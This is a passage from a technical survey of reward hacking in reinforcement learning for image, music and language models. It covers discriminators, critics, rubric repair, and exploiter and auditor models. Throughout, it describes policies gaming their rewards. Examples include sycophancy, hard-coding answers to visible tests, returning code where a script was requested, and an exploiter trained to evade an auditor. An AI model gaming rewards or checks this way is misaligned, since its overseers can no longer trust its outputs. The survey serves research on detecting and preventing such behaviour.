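Tolerating one partial success protects a response from losing its whole reward over a single doubtful judgement. The rule can still be harsh, as the last row shows, and a preliminary step makes this more likely. Yu and colleagues first stretch the scores on each criterion within the group to separate responses with similar scores. Suppose three responses score (1.0, 0.9), (0.9, 1.0) and (0.95, 0.95) on two essential criteria, all above the pass threshold. After stretching, the scores become (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). With equal weights, all three sums are the same, but the third response now has two partial successes and gets zero. When criteria have continuous scores, the rule can therefore reject a balanced response that is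 almost perfect on both criteria.

Yu and colleagues also tried to make the checks harder to fool. Where a criterion has an exact target, such as a number or a time, a language model extracts the value from the response and a fixed program compares it with the target. The extractor isn't given the target, which it could copy, or the image, which it could use to solve the problem itself. They tested this on 1,000 deliberately bad responses, split into four equal groups. The table gives the percentage of undeserved credit.

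| Setting | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Judge also sees the image | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Judge also sees the targets | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No fixed program | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

All four settings were about equally accurate on ordinary responses, at 94.6% to 95.3%, so testing only on those would not have revealed these differences. Even the full method gave undeserved credit to 18% of the adversarial cases, which are the closest to what a policy under optimisation might produce.

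Small error rates on single criteria also add up. The judge scored 95.0% of criteria correctly, but it got every criterion right on only 87.3% of responses, which had about three criteria each. With ten criteria per response and independent errors, it would get every criterion right on only 60% of responses. Any rule that lets one criterion cancel the whole reward has this problem, and limiting the veto to a few essential criteria reduces it.

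The full recipe improved a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model more than training on final answers alone did. The model's average score over 15 benchmarks started at 73.5. On three sets of training data, the full recipe raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, while training on final answers alone raised it to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. For both methods, Yu and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best on those same benchmarks, which probably inflates the scores. They also changed the criteria, the judging and the aggregation together, so the gain can't be attributed to the veto.

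*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) replaces hard cancellation with a gradual adjustment. Its method, GEAR, builds a graph of how the criteria in a rubric depend on one another, adjusts each criterion's score based on the criteria it depends on, and adds up the adjusted scores. Suppose a judge is 90% confident that a medical answer gives the right dose but only 20% confident that it names the right drug. The right dose is of little use if the drug is wrong. A hard gate with a 50% threshold would give no reward for the dose, while the simplest gradual rule, multiplying the two probabilities, would give 0.18. If the judge's confidence in the drug rose from 49% to 51%, the reward for the dose would jump from 0 to 0.9 under the hard gate but rise only from 0.44 to 0.46 under multiplication. A gradual rule is therefore less sensitive to small errors by the judge, but it leaves some reward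 for outputs that probably fail.

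## Critics trained against the generator

The detectors in the last section stay the same throughout training, so a policy can escape them by moving to outputs they don't cover. A critic keeps learning from the policy's latest outputs, so a trick that earns reward early can stop earning it later.

### How a fixed scorer falls behind

In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a frozen scorer with one that keeps learning. They collected 13,000 reference images from Google's generator Nano Banana Pro, one per prompt, and fine-tuned a weaker generator, FLUX.1-dev, to imitate them. They then trained a vision-language model to score the references above FLUX's images, froze it and used its score as the reward for training FLUX. In their own method, also called FAIL, a scorer of the same design keeps training alongside FLUX. The table gives two measures that neither run trained on.

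| Training | Steps | Prompt following (UniGen-Bench) | Human preference (HPSv3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 58.22 | 9.28 |
| Frozen scorer | 50 | 59.76 | 10.18 |
| Frozen scorer | 400 | 57.97 | 8.90 |
| Scorer that keeps learning | 400 | 62.17 | 10.82 |
| Scorer that keeps learning | 800 | 63.38 | 11.17 |

The frozen scorer's reward kept rising during training, but after 400 steps the generator was worse than it had been after imitation alone. The scorer had learned what separated the references from FLUX's early images, and those differences were of little use for judging the images FLUX produced later. FAIL also mixes reference images into its policy updates, which may account for part of the gap. Retraining the scorer took only 0.8 of the 53 seconds in each training step.

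### Telling generated outputs from references

The critic in FAIL is a discriminator. It estimates the probability $D(x)$ that an output $x$ is a reference example and not something the policy generated. It learns by minimising

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{references}}[\ln D(x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\ln(1-D(x))]$$

If the discriminator gives a reference image 0.9 and a generated image 0.2, its loss is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. If the policy improves until its image gets 0.8, the loss rises to 1.71, and the discriminator has to learn another difference between reference and generated images.

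The policy generates a group of outputs for each prompt, and a small update trains the discriminator to separate them from the references. The updated discriminator then scores the same outputs. A common choice of reward is $-\ln(1-D(x))$, which is 0.11 at $D = 0.1$, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.9. GRPO or a similar algorithm then updates the policy using this reward, either alone or combined with other components.

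A small example shows why the discriminator has to keep learning. Suppose 20% of the references and 60% of the policy's images have vivid colours, and colour is the only difference the discriminator can detect. Its loss is lowest when $D$ for each kind of image, vivid or not, equals that kind's share of the references divided by the sum of its shares in both sets.

| | Vivid | Muted |
|---|---|---|
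| Share of references | 20% | 80% |
| Share of the policy's images at first | 60% | 40% |
| $D$ at first | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Share of the policy's images later | 5% | 95% |
| $D$ after retraining | 0.80 | 0.46 |

At first the muted images receive higher rewards, so the policy makes more of them. With a frozen discriminator, this would continue until the vivid images disappeared. Retraining the discriminator reverses the incentive once vivid images are rarer in the policy's output than among the references. The two models are in balance when the shares of muted and vivid images match those in the references and $D$ is 0.5 for every image.

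### Reference images as the reward

Mao and colleagues applied this idea to Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) in a method called Adv-GRPO. They generated eight reference images per prompt with Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, and used three kinds of reward.

In the version based on PickScore, the scorer becomes the discriminator. During training, Mao and colleagues compare the average score of the generated images with that of the references. If the generated images score higher, say 22.9 against 22.5, they take this as a sign of reward hacking and retrain the last two layers of PickScore's image network to separate the two sets.

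The text-rendering reward is a fixed program, so it cannot be retrained. Mao and colleagues instead add a second component, the CLIP similarity between the generated image and a reference image. This version is a weighted sum with no critic that learns, so its results are not evidence about adversarial training.

The third version builds a discriminator on DINOv2, a network that turns an image into general-purpose visual features. DINOv2 stays frozen, and only a small classifier $h$ on top of it learns. The classifier scores the features of the whole image and those of a random selection of patches, and the reward is 0.7 times the first score plus 0.3 times the average of the second. An image that scores 0.8 as a whole and 0.2 on its patches earns 0.62. The classifier minimises a hinge loss,

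$$\max(0,\,1-h(\text{reference})) + \max(0,\,1+h(\text{generated}))$$

A reference that scores 1.4 adds nothing to this loss, and a generated image that scores −0.3 adds 0.7. The classifier therefore stops adjusting to images it already separates by a clear margin.

Twelve expert raters compared pairs of images on 100 prompts per reward setting, judging aesthetics, match with the prompt, and quality, including freedom from distortions. The table shows how often they preferred Adv-GRPO. Flow-GRPO here means training on the same fixed reward, except in the last row, where the reward is similarity to the references in DINO's features.

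| Reward in Adv-GRPO | Compared with | Adv-GRPO preferred | Lost ground on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, retrained | Flow-GRPO | 70.0% on quality | None |
| PickScore, retrained | Untrained SD3 | 72.6% on aesthetics | Quality |
| Text rendering and similarity | Flow-GRPO | 85.3% on aesthetics | None |
| Text rendering and similarity | Untrained SD3 | 77.6% on prompt match | Aesthetics, slightly |
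| DINO discriminator | Untrained SD3 | 72.4% on aesthetics | None |
| DINO discriminator | Flow-GRPO | 75.2% on aesthetics, 66.3% on quality | None reported |

The paper's introduction gives the 70% figure for aesthetics, but its abstract and results section give it for image quality. Adv-GRPO achieved these wins with nearly the same benchmark scores as Flow-GRPO. Its PickScore was 22.78 against Flow-GRPO's 22.82, and both methods rendered text with an accuracy of 0.91. Adding a KL penalty to Flow-GRPO lowered its PickScore to 21.84 and its text accuracy to 0.80.

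Retraining PickScore reduced the damage from optimising it, but raters still found the images lower in quality than those SD3 produced before any reinforcement learning. Only the DINO discriminator improved all three qualities over the original model. But it was less effective at improving any particular skill, raising text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69.

Adv-GRPO had another advantage over Flow-GRPO because it learned from a stronger generator's images. A fairer comparison is with SD3 fine-tuned directly on reference images. Raters preferred the DINO version of Adv-GRPO to that model more than 70% of the time on both aesthetics and quality, so the discriminator seems to add something beyond access to better images.

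### A discriminator beside a preference score

Ma and colleagues tested the combination most relevant to composite rewards, a discriminator with a frozen preference model, HPSv3. They used two methods. FAIL-PD backpropagates the gradient of the scores into the generator, while FAIL-PG uses only the scores themselves, as GRPO does. For FAIL-PG, they normalised the two scores separately before adding them.

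| Update uses | Reward | Prompt following | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | HPSv3 alone | 58.50 | 12.21 |
| Gradients | Discriminator alone | 62.17 | 10.82 |
| Gradients | Both | 60.88 | 12.94 |
| Scores | HPSv3 alone | 61.27 | 12.56 |
| Scores | Discriminator alone | 64.75 | 11.41 |
| Scores | Both | 64.27 | 11.75 |

When training used gradients, adding the discriminator improved both measures over HPSv3 alone. When it used only scores, adding the discriminator recovered three points of prompt following but lost most of the gain in HPSv3. Ma and colleagues describe the first row as reward hacking, but its prompt following is about level with the 58.22 from imitation alone, so the row is better evidence that prompt following failed to improve than that it got worse.

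### Chords for a live melody

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of a discriminator preventing a collapse. The trained model adds chords to a melody as a musician plays it, without access to the notes still to come. Its reward is the sum of three equally weighted terms. The first comes from learned models that score how well the chords fit the melody. The second comes from fixed rules that penalise invalid output, long silences, stopping early and playing one chord more than four times in a row. The third comes from a discriminator that compares the chord sequence with real ones and does not take the melody as input.

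Harmony is the share of time steps at which the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is the effective number of distinct chord patterns. The last two columns give results for a collection of songs not used in training.

| System | Harmony | Diversity | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
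| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| The songs' own chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

Without the discriminator, the model learned to use a few safe chords that fit almost any melody. The repetition rule didn't prevent this, probably because alternating between two chords never breaks it. The discriminator restored diversity to nearly that of real songs and slightly improved harmony. The pattern was the same when a variant of GRPO replaced PPO, with diversity of 16.9 without the discriminator and 26.6 with it.

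If the discriminator learns too fast, it soon scores every output near zero, and the policy gets little information about which attempts were better. To prevent this, Wu, Brade and colleagues updated the discriminator once for every five policy updates during the first 200 policy updates. After that, they updated it only when the average discriminator reward over the last three policy updates exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to $D$ of about 0.63. In a run of 1,000 policy updates, they updated the discriminator only 67 times, including 40 during the first 200 policy updates.

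Twelve experienced musicians then played with three anonymous systems: the imitation model, the full method, and ReaLchords, an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning without a discriminator. They played a set melody, improvised through a change of key, and improvised freely while watching the upcoming chords. The full method had the highest average rating for harmony, speed of adaptation, and the player's sense of control. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords kept returning to the same two chords.

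The two reinforcement-learning rows in the table differ only in the discriminator, so the simulations isolate its effect. The musicians' ratings could also reflect other differences, because ReaLchords trained on less data and had no bonus for varied output.

### One round with a fault-finding critic

A discriminator's score doesn't say what is wrong with an output. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train a critic that names one specific fault, and a separate validator checks whether the fault is real. Their starting point is the all-or-nothing rule from the last section. Since one failed check settles the result, a critic that can find it saves the cost of running the others. Let $R(a,c)$ be 1 when output $a$ passes check $c$ and 0 when it fails. The generator $\pi$ and the critic $\pi_c$ then play a game with opposite aims:

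$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi_c}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(a,c)\big]$$

Suppose the generator writes a short biography of Albert Einstein and gives his birthplace as New York City in the second sentence. The critic returns a reason, a sentence number and a claim of at most eight words. The validator first tests whether the claim appears in that sentence, then checks it against Wikipedia. Without the first test, the critic could win by inventing errors.

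| Critic's claim | Validator's finding | Generator's payoff | Critic's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein was born in New York City | In the text, false | 0 | 1 |
| Einstein developed the theory of relativity | In the text, true | 1 | 0 |
| Einstein was born in Paris | Not in the text | 1 | 0 |

The generator writes ten biographies per person, and the critic makes four claims about each. Both models then learn by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares a better output $a^+$ with a worse one $a^-$ through the loss

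$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(a^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-)}\right)$$

The loss falls as training makes $a^+$ more probable relative to $a^-$. For the generator, $a^+$ is a biography that passed the checks and $a^-$ is one that didn't. For the critic, $a^+$ is a confirmed fault and $a^-$ is a rejected claim.

An all-or-nothing reward gave the policy too little to learn from in the experiments with the minimum rule. RLAC probably avoids this problem because its critic is imperfect. The untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model makes about 12 false claims among the 34 in an eight-sentence biography, so a perfect critic would reject every biography. If the critic instead picked a claim at random for each of four checks, a biography with 12 false claims would pass all four 18% of the time, and a biography with six would pass 46% of the time.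 The more accurate biography would then earn more reward on average, although both contain errors.

### Facts, programs and the saving in checks

Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained on biographies of 120 people and tested on 50 others. FactTune-FS checks every claim in every biography, while ArmoRM gives each biography one learned score. The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies.

| Model | Training | True claims | False claims | Share true | Checks used |
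|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | ArmoRM | 21.0 | 10.0 | 0.677 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | FactTune-FS | 20.7 | 6.0 | 0.775 | 341,657 |
| Qwen3-4B | RLAC | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 | 48,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

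RLAC runs 4,800 checks per round (four claims in each of ten biographies for 120 people), regardless of how long the biographies are. Checking every claim takes about 20,000 checks per round for four-sentence biographies and 36,000 for eight-sentence ones. For the larger model, RLAC reduced the total number of checks 4.4-fold at four sentences and 5.7-fold at eight.

RLAC's lead in accuracy is smaller. On four-sentence biographies, the larger model scored 0.796 with RLAC and 0.786 with FactTune-FS. On eight-sentence biographies, the smaller model averaged 0.831 with RLAC and 0.793 with FactTune-FS over three runs, each with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The same fact-checking system acted as validator during training and graded the final test, so any consistent errors it makes would raise the scores of both methods.

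Programs need a different validator because nobody can list every input a program might receive. The critic proposes one input meant to break the program. The validator runs the generated program and a reference solution on that input and compares their outputs. Another language model wrote the reference solutions, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues kept those that passed the problem set's existing tests. RLAC raised the average over several programming benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2 for one 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another. Training the same models on the existing tests raised the averages to 52.3 and 55.9.

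RLAC ran 192,000 tests in training, 97.5% fewer than the rival method's 7.86 million. Much of the reduction comes from using 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. RLAC ran 96 tests per problem, compared with about 357 for the rival method. Testing programs takes little compute anyway, so the reduction matters more for checking facts.

In programming, a critic that kept learning proposed better tests than a frozen one. The share of proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% with the frozen critic but stayed above 39% with the learning critic. The generator trained against the learning critic solved 93.3% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, two more problems than the one trained against the frozen critic, which solved 92.1%.

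In the biographies, the frozen critic gave a slightly higher share of true claims, 0.825 against 0.817 for the 4-billion-parameter model. But the generator trained against the frozen critic made only 17.8 true claims per biography, down from 19.6 before training. It had learned to avoid the critic partly by writing less, and the accuracy score doesn't measure that loss.

### Exploited and unstable critics

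A discriminator is still a learned score, and the policy can exploit its errors between updates. Ma and colleagues compared discriminators built on three different networks. When the generator followed the discriminator's gradients, it scored 60.65 on prompt following and 10.28 on HPSv3 with the discriminator built on DINO features, and 62.70 and 12.35 with one built on FLUX itself. Ma and colleagues suggest that the DINO discriminator did worse because its smaller network's gradients were easier to hack and because it wasn't given the prompt. The experiment can't separate these explanations. When the generator used only the discriminator's scores, the results were similar for all three.

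When Wu, Brade and colleagues removed the rule penalties in the music experiments but kept the discriminator, the policy produced sequences that weren't valid chords. Restoring just the penalty for invalid output fixed this. The simple rule was more dependable here than the discriminator, even though the discriminator had been trained on real music. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456, as the policy responded less to the melody.

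Training can also collapse. FAIL-PG, the version that uses only scores, improved quickly but collapsed after about 450 steps, and without the initial imitation stage it could collapse within about 100 steps. FAIL-PD was still improving at 2,000 steps. Skipping the imitation stage lowered FAIL-PD's prompt-following score from 63.38 to 55.23, but its preference score, HPSv3, stayed at about 11.2, so someone watching only HPSv3 would have missed the decline.

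Ma and colleagues traced the instability of FAIL-PG to a few images that had drifted unusually far from the starting model and dominated the update. They remove any image whose estimated KL divergence exceeds the batch average by more than two standard deviations. This kept training stable for 800 steps, the longest run they report, and raised prompt following from 64.75 to 65.49.

A fault-finding critic can also be poor at its task early in training. With RLAC, the share of true claims first fell from 0.653 to 0.641 because the untrained critic often named trivial faults or none at all.

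### The references set a ceiling and a style

A discriminator rewards resemblance to the references, whether or not that improves the images. If the references contain distorted hands in 10% of images and the policy learns to draw hands correctly every time, the discriminator can use correct hands as a sign that an image is generated. Adv-GRPO's retraining trigger has the same limitation. If the policy's images became better than the references, their higher scores would trigger retraining just as reward hacking would.

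The trained model also picks up the style of its references. Mao and colleagues used this to train SD3 toward anime and science-fiction pictures by changing only the reference set. A designer who wants better anatomy and takes all the references from one generator will also get that generator's style of lighting and composition. Ma and colleagues warn that their method copies any bias or harmful content in the references as faithfully as it copies quality.

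The starting model also limits the gains. FAIL-PD raised FLUX's score for rendering text from 32.2 to 52.9, but Qwen-Image scores 76.1. Ma and colleagues conclude that this kind of training refines existing abilities and can't supply ones that pretraining left out. More references help only up to a point. Increasing the number from 4,000 to 13,000 raised FAIL-PD's prompt-following score from 60.0 to 63.4, while Mao and colleagues got the same similarity to their references with 200 images as with 1,000.

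### When a validator is available

A fault-finding critic avoids this ceiling because the validator compares the output with the facts, not with examples of good work. But the validator must be right much more often than chance. If it gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$ in either direction, the difference in expected reward between a real fault and a false accusation is multiplied by $1-2e$, so 80% of the difference remains at a 10% error rate and none at 50%. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the smaller model's share of true claims ended at 0.607, down from 0.619 before training.

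Good validators exist where a claim has a checkable answer. A validator can run a program on a test input, look up a date of birth in an encyclopedia, or check whether each atom in a molecule has a possible number of bonds. But only laboratory experiments can confirm whether the molecule will work as a drug, and thousands of them would take too long to run during training.

Images fall between these cases. If a critic objects that a shop sign is misspelled, text-recognition software can check. If it objects that a hand has six fingers, the validator has to be another vision model, which may miscount fingers on the same hands that the generator gets wrong. The policy could then exploit the validator as it would any fixed scorer. An objection such as "the composition is dull" can't be checked, so the designer has to rely on human preferences or on a discriminator with carefully chosen references.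 Wu, Zhang and colleagues expect their method to extend to stories and scientific writing, but they tested it only on facts and programs.

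## Searching the reward for loopholes

A critic looks for faults in single outputs. Designers can run the same kind of search on the reward itself, looking for outputs that score high but are bad, and then changing the reward so that they score lower. The basic procedure is a review loop:

1. Train the policy on the current reward.
2. Collect high-scoring outputs and show them to a judge that plays no part in the reward.
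3. Read the outputs that this judge rates poorly and name the failure they share.
4. Write a check for that failure and add it to the reward.
5. Retrain and repeat.

The review starts with high-scoring outputs because exploits are concentrated there. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs have a flaw that the reward favours, and 15 of those 20 are among the 50 highest scorers. A reviewer who reads the top 50 will find 15 flawed outputs, compared with an average of one in a random sample of 50. Ban and colleagues reviewed their image generator this way, and the next section describes their audit of 205 failures.

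Language models can also run the loop. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to diagnose each output during training, summarise the diagnoses and revise the rubric. It stores every diagnosis and past edit, and searches them before each revision to check whether a failure has occurred before and whether an earlier fix worked. After training on science questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.6% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 38.8% for the best competing method and 35.0% before training. The test has fixed answers, so this gain doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. But the reported uncertainty covers only repeated tests of one trained model, and another training run might give a different gap.

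The other studies in this section also trained language models.

### Attacking the criteria before training

Suppose a language model writes a rubric for a question about the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for such answers before training.

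In RubricArmor, an attacker model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion in a rubric despite a serious defect. The attack succeeds only if the usual judge gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if it lowers that answer's score and a reviewer model finds that the valid criteria are still intact. The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

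Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured the quality of the rubrics using pairs of answers from nine test sets, where one answer in each pair is known to be better.

| Rubric | Better answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the prompt | 70.1% |
| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor, attacker only describes possible defects | 71.7% |
| RubricArmor, attacker writes answers without deliberate defects | 72.8% |
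| RubricArmor, full method | 77.1% |

An actual bad answer is more useful than a description of one, because the judges can check whether it has the defect and still gets full marks. Repairs based on descriptions alone made the rubrics worse than the originals on one set of difficult chat prompts, perhaps because they penalised good answers for imagined faults. The full method hardly lengthened the rubrics; on one benchmark, the average rose from 4.4 criteria to 4.7.

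The benefit varies with the model that writes and repairs the rubric. On JudgeBench, one of the sources of test pairs, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with it reached a length-adjusted win rate of 24.3% on AlpacaEval, compared with 22.8% for the best competitor and 15.6% before training. For a newer 4-billion-parameter model, the lead over the best competitor was only 0.3 points. The study did not measure how often these policies exploited their rubrics, so it gives only indirect evidence that RubricArmor prevents reward hacking. A policy also tries many thousands of outputs, so it could find loopholes that an attacker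 model misses in a few rounds.

### Repairing criteria during training

CARE, whose veto was described earlier, updates its criteria in response to the policy's answers. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a reference answer for each prompt. At each training step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with the reference. If the policy's answer meets a criterion only through a loophole, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds an anti-hacking constraint. If the judge finds no loophole, it turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

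Li, Song and colleagues give examples of both. A user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only a script, so the policy returned Python code. CARE added the requirement that the script be for a broadcast. On another prompt, the policy got credit for "detailed examples and specific studies" about music and plant growth while discussing the subject only in general terms. The stricter criterion required at least two named studies, though a policy could exploit this too by making up the names.

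The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training | Arena-Hard-2.0 | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 74.8 |
| Imitating the reference answers | 1.3 | 82.2 |
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 |
| Loophole repair only | 5.3 | 82.9 |
| Loophole repair only, no veto | 3.4 | 80.8 |
| Loophole repair only, no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 |
| Sharper criteria only | 9.3 | 81.1 |
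| CARE, full method | 10.7 | 83.9 |

CARE used a stronger model's answers as references, but imitating those answers gave a score of only 1.3 on Arena-Hard, so access to them alone doesn't explain CARE's result. The references seem to help mainly by making the judge's decisions about loopholes more reliable. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of these decisions when the judge had a reference and 67.1% when it didn't.

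Sharper criteria produced most of the gain on Arena-Hard, but closing loopholes mattered more as training went on. With a fixed rubric, the policy's win rate against the reference answers peaked at around step 100 and then fell. With sharper criteria alone, it peaked at around step 200. Only the full method was still improving at step 300, when its win rate was 47%. All of these models are still weak on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 scores 79.3.

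CARE's repairs take effect slowly because it revises the rubric of one prompt at a time, and each revision matters only when that prompt comes up again, about 94 steps later. Over 300 steps, each prompt's rubric gets only two or three revisions that affect training. A trick that CARE has blocked on one prompt may still earn reward on others.

### Revising the whole scoring procedure

When scores are added together, high scores on other criteria can outweigh a low score on a new one, such as a criterion against made-up statistics. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a model revise the criteria, how each one is scored, and how the scores are combined. For example, the model could replace a score on a scale with a fixed deduction.

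Every five training steps, this designer model reads recent outputs and their component scores, diagnoses a failure and proposes several revised procedures. EvoRS then rescores the same outputs under the current procedure and each proposal. A proposal replaces the current procedure only if it corrects the diagnosed failure, preserves the scores of good outputs and still distinguishes between outputs for the same prompt.

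The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on roleplay. Quality is the average score from three judge models. The hacking rate measures known reward-hacking patterns, and the missed-failure rate measures serious errors that the reward may fail to penalize.

| Training reward | Quality | Hacking rate, % | Missed-failure rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 60.9 | 6.1 | 13.0 |
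| One fixed rubric for all prompts | 59.9 | 7.4 | 16.0 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 60.0 | 8.5 | 22.0 |
| Criteria added from policy outputs (RLER) | 59.6 | 9.6 | 18.0 |
| Criteria from pairwise comparisons (OpenRS) | 58.6 | 8.8 | 15.5 |
| EvoRS | 65.7 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

The four competing methods all lowered quality and increased hacking. When Li, Chen and colleagues restricted EvoRS to revising criteria, quality reached only 61.2. It reached only 60.6 when they took the final procedure from a full EvoRS run and used it as a fixed reward from the start. A reward that suits a trained policy may therefore be a poor one to start training with. Strict checks, for instance, might fail nearly every early output and leave GRPO with little to compare.

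EvoRS helped less in other settings. Writing quality rose from 54.9 to 57.0, compared with 56.5 when each prompt had a fixed rubric. Roleplay quality rose from 64.5 to 66.4 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

### An exploiter and an auditor

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains two other models. The exploiter is a language model trained to get high scores without being detected by the auditor. The auditor is a small network that estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuine rather than an exploit. Its input is the reward model's internal activations instead of the text, because responses with the same final score can produce different activations.

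To learn, the auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the exploiter's high-scoring responses may simply be good. Beigi and colleagues select examples using

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

$G$ is the amount by which the exploiter's response outscores the one people preferred, divided by the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. $C$ measures how closely the response's activations follow the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one, where 1 is a perfect match. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the exploiter's 3.5, then $G = 1.5$. With $C = 0.9$, $S = 0.15$ and the response is probably good. With $C = 0.2$, $S = 1.2$ and it is a likely exploit.

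In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor and train a new policy on the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\gamma$ sets the severity. They tested the auditor on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with high scores. The reward model gave the two groups averages of 0.91 and 0.89, while the auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, a response with the average genuine values receives 0.72 and one with the average exploitative values receives 0.04. Like the product veto, this rule needs rewards that never fall below zero.

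The table gives percentages for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, except helpfulness, which is a score. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and test gaming means cheating on visible programming tests, for example by hard-coding the answers.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Test gaming | Programs that pass hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
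| PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| With the auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The auditor removed most of the added sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness. Test gaming was two thirds less common than with PPO, but still nearly five times as common as before training.

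Retraining the reward model on the exploiter's responses helped less than using the auditor. Beigi and colleagues say this is because retraining is a one-time fix, while the auditor acts throughout training. That explanation is incomplete, because they freeze the auditor too. The auditor's access to the activations may matter more.

An auditor works best on the kind of exploit it was trained on. One trained on sycophancy lowered test gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on test gaming lowered it to 19.6%. The sycophancy auditor did also cut the length of padded answers from 347 tokens to 178. An exploiter trained only to game tests also became more sycophantic, with a sycophancy rate of 58.7% instead of 36.2%.

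### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each training step, rather than searching for loopholes. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore earns nothing on the steps that omit that criterion. The method scores all outputs in a group on the same criteria to keep their rewards comparable.

Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out. One answer beats the group average by 0.8 on a single criterion, and another beats it by 0.2 on each of four criteria. Under dropout, both lead by 0.4 on average. But the first answer's lead is either 0.8 or 0, so its standard deviation is 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the second. The extra noise may make the model slower to learn tricks aimed at one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

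Rubrics often contain several criteria that measure the same thing. If three criteria overlap completely, dropping each one independently half the time removes all three on only 12.5% of steps. A second version drops similar criteria together, which improved results further in both subjects the study tested.

The study used GPT-4o mini as the judge for training on medical and science rubrics, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only for evaluation. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model. Excess credit is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted but the stronger judge rejected. The last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

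| Test | Criteria hidden | Best score in the run | Late score | Late excess credit, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| ResearchQA | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Ending the ordinary ResearchQA run at its best point would have given a score of 67.5, ten points more than the dropout run averaged late in training. Stopping at the right time would therefore have helped more than dropout, but a designer can identify that time only with a judge outside the reward.

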